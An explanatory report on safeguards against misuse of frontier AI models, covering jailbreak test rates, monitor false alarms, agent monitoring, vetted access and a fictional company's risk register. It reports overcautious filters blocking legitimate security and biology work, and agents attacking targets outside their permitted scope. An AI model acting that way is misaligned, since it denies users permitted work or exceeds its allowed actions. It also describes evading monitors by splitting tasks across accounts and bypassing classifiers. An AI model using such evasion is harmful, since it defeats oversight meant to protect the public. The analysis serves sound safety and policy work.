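The newest system has the best record, but testers found only one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, which is a small number to judge by. At the oldest system's rate, they would have expected about four, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The size of the drop in refusals depends on which version of the older design is the baseline. Anthropic reports a fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Compared with that version, the drop is about a third.

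A system's test results also depend on who attacks it. None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table. Expert testers outside the programme found one, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025, but the effort required had risen sharply. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Protections in other subjects were often much weaker, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't noticeably better at resisting attack. In one public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. The institute thinks the developer's effort and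 spending matter most.

Seven hours of expert work would barely slow down an intelligence service, but the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on difficult science questions, and the model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A novice who gets past the filter may therefore receive worse advice and not notice. But since one jailbreak lowered the score much less than the other, attackers may find others that lower it even less.

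### Ten thousand false alarms

Filters and monitors have to find a few attackers among a very large number of honest users. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and its detector catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. The detector would find 95 malicious accounts and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

P(malicious | flagged) = (0.95 × 100) ÷ (0.95 × 100 + 0.001 × 9,999,900) ≈ 0.9%

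More than 99% of the flagged accounts are therefore honest, even though the detector sounds excellent. This is the base-rate problem. When attackers are rare, the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on how often the detector flags honest accounts. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would find five more attackers but would not reduce the 10,000 false alarms.

If a person spent half an hour on each flagged account, reviewing them all would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. Developers therefore review in stages. Suppose a slower, more careful detector examines only the flagged accounts, catches 95% of the attackers among them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest users.

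| After this stage | Attackers still flagged | Honest accounts still flagged | Time for a person to review them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 95 | 10,000 | About 5,000 hours |
| Second detector | 90 | 100 | 95 hours |

Nearly half of the remaining accounts are malicious, and one person could review them in less than three weeks. But ten attackers have escaped detection, because each stage misses a few. A developer can offset this by making the first stage more sensitive, since it only passes cases on and doesn't block anyone. Anthropic's probe works this way, and the system refuses fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe flags.

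The example assumes that the two detectors make different mistakes. If the second misses everyone the first missed, adding it doesn't catch any more attackers. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed with their classifier less than two classifiers agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier let the fewest attacks through.

The action taken after an alarm also matters. If a safeguard wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless messages and the errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 such messages has about a 39% chance of at least one refusal. A wrong refusal is a minor nuisance if the user only has to rephrase a question, but it would be unreasonable to ban someone for it. Developers can therefore block single answers automatically and ban only accounts with a pattern of alarms that a person has checked.

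### Why agents are harder to monitor

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon usually has to ask about something recognisable. An agent takes many small actions, most of which also occur in legitimate work. The GTG-1002 spies got started by giving Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. The Frontier Model Forum notes that attackers can also split a task among several accounts.

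Suppose a monitor alerts staff when an account makes ten suspicious requests in a day. An attacker making 40 requests from one account would trigger the alert, but could avoid it by making eight from each of five accounts. The developer can look for accounts that share payment details, network addresses or habits. Honest colleagues in the same office share these too, so linking accounts creates more false alarms. A developer also can't see what the same person does with a competitor's model. Companies could share such information, but the Forum says privacy, the law and commercial interests make this difficult.

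*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test of a system that screens the work of agents that design genetic sequences. In one category of simulated attack, tasks were divided into separate actions. Checking each action separately missed all 60 tasks, but checking the whole session caught all 60 and didn't flag any of 60 harmless sessions.

This is good evidence that monitors should look at more than one action at a time, but weak evidence of how often they would succeed. The test was small and artificial, and it puts no upper limit on how often the system would fail against kinds of splitting the test didn't model. The system raised no false alarms in 60 sessions, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, which would mean 500,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions. A variant of one of its detectors wrongly flagged 21.7% of harmless sessions. A check of one session also can't find a task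 that someone has spread over several.

Long sessions are a separate problem, because a catch rate measured on short questions may be a poor guide to an agent that works for 15 hours. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists separate error rates for short requests, conversations with several turns and very long texts. The researchers used the long texts only for testing, to find out whether a probe trained on shorter material still worked on them.

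A developer has to keep an account's records to follow it over time. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic keeps data from these two models for 30 days in almost all cases, partly to catch misuse spread over many requests. Thirty days would cover all of Vapor Panda's 11-day campaign, but only a small part of a biological project that takes a year. Keeping records for longer would catch more slow projects, but it would also reduce every customer's privacy.

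Monitoring also has to be quick enough to prevent harm. Some break-ins take only a few hours, so in cyber cases the developer needs to block misuse automatically and have a person review it afterwards. A biological project leaves more time for a person to investigate before anyone gets hurt.

Limits on tools and permissions avoid some of these problems because they don't require anyone to recognise bad intent. If an agent's network connection reaches only the systems that its user has permission to test, the agent can't attack anyone else's, whatever its instructions. Written limits are weaker. GPT-6 Astra occasionally attacked a simulated target outside its scope even when AISI's instructions ruled this out. Network limits don't stop a criminal who connects the model to his own tools.

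### What restrictions cost defenders and researchers

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

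Security specialists soon complained that Fable 5's filters were too broad. According to SC Media, an IBM researcher said the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post, and another specialist said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the filters. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem was.

Anthropic tightened the filters further after researchers at Amazon found a way around them that made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The benefit may have been small, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down Amazon's discovery, which had led the US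 government to restrict exports of the model, but anyone with access to the weaker models could check the claim.

Counting jailbreaks without considering how much they help an attacker can lead to expensive and unnecessary restrictions. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale that scores four things: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily they can use it and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that revealed a certain famous software flaw would have been serious in 2021, before anyone knew about the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects that flaw.

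Some cyber work is hard to classify however good the filter is. A penetration tester does much the same things as an attacker, but with the owner's permission, which a filter can't confirm from the text of a request. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Fable 5 blocks prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk ones, such as penetration testing. It also blocks a large share of low-risk requests, including some searches for flaws that other tools could find, but usually allows plainly defensive work such as installing updates.

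Biologists have the same difficulty, since making a vaccine can involve growing the pathogen it protects against. Fable 5 initially passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these transfers by about 85%, which mainly helped people with medical or educational questions. The filters still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

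A low average refusal rate can hide this kind of burden. Suppose a service refuses 0.05% of all requests, and every refusal falls on specialists who send 0.1% of all requests. Half of the specialists' requests would fail, but almost no other customer would notice.

### Vetted access

Developers increasingly give approved users a less restricted version of a model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two products built on one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Biologists got this option later than security specialists. Anthropic was still setting up its programme for biologists with the US government when it enrolled the first participants, and other researchers in biology and chemistry had to use weaker models.

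OpenAI introduced a similar programme for cybersecurity in February 2026. It verifies individuals' identities automatically and gives the highest tiers a model with extra cyber abilities. OpenAI's later Daybreak programme requires approval and monitors use, and since 1 September individual members have had to log in with a physical security key, according to The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. The key makes a stolen password much less useful. For client work, OpenAI gives access only to approved security companies, which can't pass it on. It may also require logs, human oversight and a defined list of systems to test.

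Vetting also makes the base-rate problem easier to manage. Among 10,000 approved users, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises about ten false alarms, few enough for a person to investigate each one properly. The developer knows what each user is supposed to be doing, so it can look for departures from that purpose.

But a smaller pool of users with more powerful tools is also a more attractive target. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people can fake credentials, change jobs or abuse a genuine position, and that manual checks are hard to scale. Small organisations, many of them poorly defended, may also lack the staff to meet the requirements. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That should help organisations that can't afford the tools, though they still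 have to pass the checks.

When a developer can't verify the attribute that an access restriction depends on, it can end up blocking legitimate users too. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including American defenders. Most users didn't regain access until 1 July.

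### Do blocked attackers just switch models?

According to the displacement argument, strict safeguards on closed models achieve little because attackers can turn to open-weight models. Users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded. In AISI's more recent cyber tests, the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones. ARTEX users prefer DeepSeek models partly because they lack visible safeguards, which suggests that some attackers already choose models on this basis.

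Blocking an attacker doesn't remove the whole risk, but it can still reduce it. As an invented example, suppose 100 attackers each have a 10% chance of success with the best closed model, 6% with an open-weight model and 2% without AI. If the closed model's developer blocks them all, and 70 switch to the open-weight model while 30 go without AI, the expected number of successes falls from 10 to 4.8.

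| Situation | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the closed model | 10 |
| The developer blocks everyone | 4.8 |
| Six months later, the open-weight model is as good as the closed one was | 7.6 |

Blocking prevents about half the attacks at first and about a quarter after the open-weight model catches up. By then the closed model has probably improved too, so blocking access to the new version prevents further harm.

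Attackers who switch to an open-weight model have to run it themselves or pay someone else to. Those who keep using a safeguarded model lose time trying to defeat the safeguards, and may get worse answers. These obstacles matter most for people who are easily discouraged. Righetti, for example, expects most people who start on a biological attack to give up within three months. A state can wait for a better open-weight model or build its own.

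The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it. It expects most dangerous abilities to spread eventually, because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling. The delay helps only if defenders use it. A few months can be enough to find and fix many software flaws. New laws, vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer, so the same delay may help less against biological attacks unless governments start preparing before the ability appears.

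Theft of a closed model's weights would remove the delay, since the thief would have the newest model immediately. The thief would also avoid all of the developer's other safeguards, so protection against theft matters more as those safeguards improve.

### Screening orders and fixing software

Measures outside AI become more important as open-weight models improve. A company that sells synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. These checks work equally well whether the buyer got instructions from an unrestricted model, a textbook or a former colleague. They are less effective if the buyer can go to a competitor that doesn't screen, which is the main argument for making screening compulsory.

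In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, the median estimate of the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks, leading models had to have closed weights, and major economies required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

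The experts thought the whole package would remove about 90% of the added risk. The published estimates don't show how much each measure contributes, and the package rules out open-weight models, which attackers could otherwise switch to. A developer that only improves its own filters therefore can't claim the full 90%.

In cybersecurity, the nearest equivalent is fixing flaws faster than attackers can use them. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI says that Codex Security, its tool that looks for flaws and suggests repairs, has contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws. The company doesn't say how many of those flaws attackers would have used. A fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw in everyone else's systems. Google saw an attacker automate this process. The time between a fix's release and its installation therefore matters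 most.

### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Developers cannot tell from any single measurement whether all these safeguards are enough. Some therefore write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind, for example, requires a documented case before general release. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used similar documents.

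A safety case starts with a specific claim, for example that a deployment will not raise the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic by more than a stated amount. The developer breaks this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The simplest safety case is that the model can't provide enough help to matter. Once tests can no longer support that, the developer has to rely on safeguards and show that filters stop most attackers, monitoring catches many of the others, thieves can't take the weights, and staff can repair new weaknesses quickly.

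How a risk estimate combines claims about separate safeguards needs as much scrutiny as the claims themselves. Suppose filters stop 90 of 100 attackers, and monitoring catches half of all attackers in tests. The ten who beat the filters are probably the most skilled, so monitoring may catch only one of them. Nine would then get through, rather than the five predicted by multiplying the two failure rates. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately, because a combination can have weaknesses that none of its parts has alone.

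The developer writes its own safety case and usually wants to release the model, so someone else should try to find flaws in the case. An outside reviewer might ask who the testers were, how long they tried and whether they had the tools and patience of the attackers in the threat model. If the testers were paid amateurs, their results would be weak evidence that the safeguards could stop a state.

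A safety case also goes out of date. The developer should set out in advance which events would trigger a review, such as a public universal jailbreak, a new tool connected to the model or a rise in banned accounts, and what it will do while it investigates. If Anthropic's filters failed, for example, the company could send all biology questions to a weaker model within hours. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, so its safety case has to hold for every copy that people might still be using years later.

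## What does the threat model of one deployment look like in full?

A developer can't write a safety case for a product without a threat model of that product. In this example, a fictional company called Larkfield plans to sell a general-purpose AI agent to businesses and individuals. Larkfield runs the agent on its own servers, so it can monitor use and close accounts. The agent can browse the web, write and run code, and use scientific software to analyse biological data and send experiments to a remote laboratory. All numbers in the example are illustrative.

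### Two entries in the register

Larkfield keeps its threat model in a risk register, with one entry for each scenario. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to specify the actor, the weaknesses and techniques the actor would use, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. It also advises them to state their assumptions, such as which tools and skills the attack requires. Larkfield gives each entry an owner, who must keep it up to date. A real register would have many more entries than these two.

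| Illustrative entry | Novice seeking biological help | State-linked espionage group |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A science graduate tries to make a known virus and start an epidemic | Experienced hackers, at about OC4 on RAND's scale, steal secrets from companies and ministries |
| Access route | Ordinary individual account | Stolen business accounts, and accounts opened through front companies |
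| Bottleneck | Practical laboratory skill | Staff time, which limits the number of targets |
| Evidence | A trial of 2025 models found no clear benefit, but Larkfield's tests can't rule out meaningful help from its newer model | Real campaigns, and the agent's results on simulated networks without defenders |
| Consequence | 1 million deaths (100,000 to 10 million) | $5 million per intrusion, and possible sabotage later |
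| Likelihood without safeguards | Adds a 1 in 10,000 chance a year (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000) | Adds 40 successful intrusions a year (10 to 160) |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring, and laboratory tools for vetted users only | Identity checks, filters, account monitoring and limits on network access |
| Residual risk | About 1 in 180,000 a year | 16 intrusions a year |
| Owner | Head of biosecurity | Head of threat intelligence |

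Both likelihoods compare attackers who have Larkfield's agent with attackers who have no AI agent. Larkfield's board set a limit for each entry before seeing the results. It will accept an added chance of an epidemic of up to 1 in 100,000 a year, and up to 20 added intrusions a year.

### How many intrusions remain?

Larkfield expects its safeguards to stop 32 of the 40 intrusions. Some of the blocked attackers will switch to an open-weight agent, so Larkfield can't count all 32 as prevented. It assumes that half of the blocked attempts will be retried with such an agent, and that this agent is half as effective as Larkfield's.

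| Step | Calculation | Intrusions a year (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Added by the agent without safeguards | | 40 |
| Stopped by safeguards | 80% of 40 | −32 |
| Restored by switching | 32 × ½ × ½ | +8 |
| Remaining | 40 − 32 + 8 | 16 |

The safeguards therefore achieve a net reduction of 24 intrusions. Of the 16 that remain, eight go through Larkfield's agent and eight through the open-weight one. As a formula:

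Residual = U × [1 − s × (1 − m × e)]

Here *U* is the number of intrusions the agent would add, *s* is the share that safeguards stop, *m* is the share of blocked attempts that move to another agent, and *e* is that agent's effectiveness compared with Larkfield's.

The calculation works only because the baseline contains no AI agents. If the 40 were measured against a baseline that included open-weight agents, attackers who switched to those agents would already be counted in it, and adding eight would count them twice.

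Under the same assumptions, if Larkfield never released its agent, half of the attempts would use the open-weight agent, which is half as effective, and this would add 10 intrusions. Releasing Larkfield's agent with safeguards raises the number added to 16, so Larkfield's marginal contribution is six intrusions.

### Which assumption matters most?

Larkfield changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

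| Assumption | Central value | Range | Intrusions remaining (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions the agent would add | 40 | 10 to 160 | 4 to 64 |
| Share that safeguards stop | 80% | 95% to 50% | 11.5 to 25 |
| Share of blocked attempts that move | 50% | 20% to 90% | 11.2 to 22.4 |
| Effectiveness of the open-weight agent | 50% | 25% to 100% | 12 to 24 |

The number of intrusions the agent would add affects the answer most because it is by far the least certain. Such a wide range is realistic because CrowdStrike's figures for the Vapor Panda campaign alone are consistent with very different success rates.

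If Larkfield were equally unsure of all four values, the share that safeguards stop would matter most. Lowering it by a tenth, from 80% to 72%, increases intrusions by 2.4, to 18.4, while raising the 40 by a tenth adds only 1.6.

Murray and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis to find where more research would most reduce uncertainty. For Larkfield, that means studying how many more organisations an experienced team can break into with the agent. The answer would help the board decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but not which safeguards to choose, because if the other assumptions hold, safeguards remove 60% of the added intrusions whether the agent would add 10 or 160.

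### Why biology gets a stricter limit

Larkfield's limits allow 20 intrusions a year but only one epidemic in 100,000 years. At $5 million each, 20 intrusions cost $100 million. An epidemic that kills 1 million people costs about $8.3 trillion at the rate implied by Righetti's figures, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of one each year has an expected cost of about $83 million a year. The two limits therefore allow similar expected losses, although they allow intrusions 2 million times as often as epidemics.

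The $5 million estimate of the average intrusion's cost is weak, but even if the average were $50 million, a single epidemic would cost the same as 166,000 intrusions.

Aviation regulators already set very low limits on how often disasters may happen. According to Murray and colleagues, US rules require failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to happen less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. That limit applies to each aircraft, whereas Larkfield's covers all its customers together, so the two aren't directly comparable.

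Another reason for strictness is that some harm can't be undone. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". Larkfield can learn from a break-in and improve its safeguards before the next one, but it may not get that chance after an epidemic.

### With or without the laboratory tools

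The laboratory tools are the main reason the biological entry is hard to accept. Larkfield's experts think the tools account for 80% of the chance that the agent adds, and written advice for the other 20%. Filters and monitoring cut each part by 80%, after allowing for people who switch to other models. Vetting would keep the tools from 90% of the remaining attackers who would use them.

| Version of the product | Added chance of an epidemic in a year (illustrative) | Expected deaths a year (illustrative) |
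|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Filters and monitoring, tools for everyone | 1 in 50,000 | 20 |
| Filters and monitoring, tools for vetted users | About 1 in 180,000 | 5.6 |
| Filters and monitoring, no tools | 1 in 250,000 | 4 |

With the tools open to everyone, the product exceeds the limit of 1 in 100,000 even with good filters. Either removing the tools or restricting them to vetted users would bring it within the limit, so Larkfield has to compare the benefits of those two options. Giving vetted users the tools adds 1.6 expected deaths a year compared with removing them, or about $13 million at the same conversion rate. If hospitals and laboratories would gain more than that, Larkfield should offer the tools to vetted users. Opening them to everyone would need to bring about $120 million more in benefits to justify the added risk, and the product would still exceed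 the limit.

These are central estimates. At the top of the likelihood range, each chance is ten times as high, and even the version without tools exceeds the limit. Larkfield's board therefore has to say in advance which estimate the limit applies to. Larkfield can release the agent with restricted tools if the board chooses the central estimate, but if it chooses the upper one, Larkfield needs much better filters or better evidence that the true risk is lower.

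Removing a tool from the product doesn't necessarily lower the rating of the model inside it. The top CBRN tier in OpenAI's governance framework includes any model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" to produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. A customer might make that connection even if the developer doesn't. Larkfield therefore also has to stop unvetted customers from attaching their own laboratory tools, or removing the tool will achieve little.

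### What would force a revision?

When OpenAI accepts a risk under that framework, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer hold. Its examples of events that could require an updated report are further training that changes what a model can do, new uses or connections that raise the risk, and a serious incident. Larkfield writes its own conditions into the register, with numbers where it can.

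| Event | Illustrative trigger | What Larkfield does |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It passes a test that the current model fails, or Larkfield can't rule out a higher capability threshold | Re-estimates both entries before release |
| New tool | The agent can control more laboratory equipment or reach more networks | Keeps the tool off until the owner has revised the entry |
| Trial result | AI raises the share of novices who complete the laboratory work by ten percentage points | Raises the biological estimate and suspends access to the laboratory tools |
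| Incident | Investigators confirm 15 intrusions through the agent in a year, or someone publishes a universal jailbreak | Tightens safeguards at once, then revises the entry |
| Open-weight model | A new one is at least 75% as effective as Larkfield's agent | Recalculates the espionage entry |

The trigger of 15 intrusions allows for chance variation. Larkfield expects eight a year through its own agent. If that estimate is correct and intrusions happen independently, nine or more would occur in about 41% of years, and 15 or more in less than 2%. But a count below 15 isn't reassuring by itself, because Larkfield doesn't detect every intrusion.

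The open-weight trigger comes from the residual-risk formula. If the open-weight agent were 75% as effective as Larkfield's, switching to it would restore 12 intrusions instead of eight, and the total would reach the limit of 20. If the two agents were equally effective, 24 intrusions would remain, but 20 would occur even without Larkfield's agent, so the company's marginal contribution would fall from six to four. A strong enough open-weight agent would therefore make the absolute risk unacceptable under Larkfield's limit and also strengthen the argument that withholding Larkfield's agent would achieve little.

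Revisions can also loosen safeguards. If a large trial with current models found no benefit to novices, Larkfield could lower its biological estimate and perhaps speed up vetting.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI couldn't rule out in August 2026 that its new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. The company so paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and it planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment.

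An incident can force changes even if no customer intended harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused some work with models that could run code or reach the internet. It also built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

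Larkfield also needs a fixed review date, because gradual changes may never set off a trigger. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, though it can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

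### Who decides?

The owners of the two entries recommend safeguards, but they shouldn't decide whether to release the product. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, make the final decision. They then send the risk report and internal criticism of it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that must also approve certain reports.

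At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions. The committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to court testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group points out that the public knows little about when or why.

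In both companies, the executives who judge the risk also run the business that profits from a release. Larkfield's chief executive likewise decides on the advice of a risk officer, but a board committee must approve any release that exceeds a limit. If an open-weight model raised the espionage figure to 24, the chief executive couldn't continue just by arguing that Larkfield was responsible for only four of the 24. Anthropic has a similar rule for decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk.

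### How outside reviewers get in

Larkfield asks outside experts to check its estimates before the board sees them. To test whether a cybersecurity expert was reviewing carefully, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all three. Larkfield could run the same test, as long as it removed the false figures afterwards.

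Reviewers then need to test the agent itself, with and without safeguards. Developers may not want to share the model, and reviewers may not want to reveal their test prompts. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts. That arrangement would suit the biological entry, because the prompts may be sensitive.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. GovAI calls the first condition "a very high bar", and a product like Larkfield's could pose a serious misuse risk without meeting it. The trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their findings may arrive after the decision.

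Developers also influence what reviewers publish. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with now control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full text.

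ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These first assessments cover models' behaviour and safeguards during training and internal use. An equivalent review of Larkfield would not examine either of its two entries, because both concern misuse by customers.

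Outside review is mostly voluntary in the United States. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord in September that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Illinois will require independent compliance audits from January 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A compliance audit could confirm that Larkfield followed its procedures without checking whether its estimate of 40 intrusions was sensible. Larkfield therefore asks its reviewers to publish their own figure for each entry's residual risk next to the company's.
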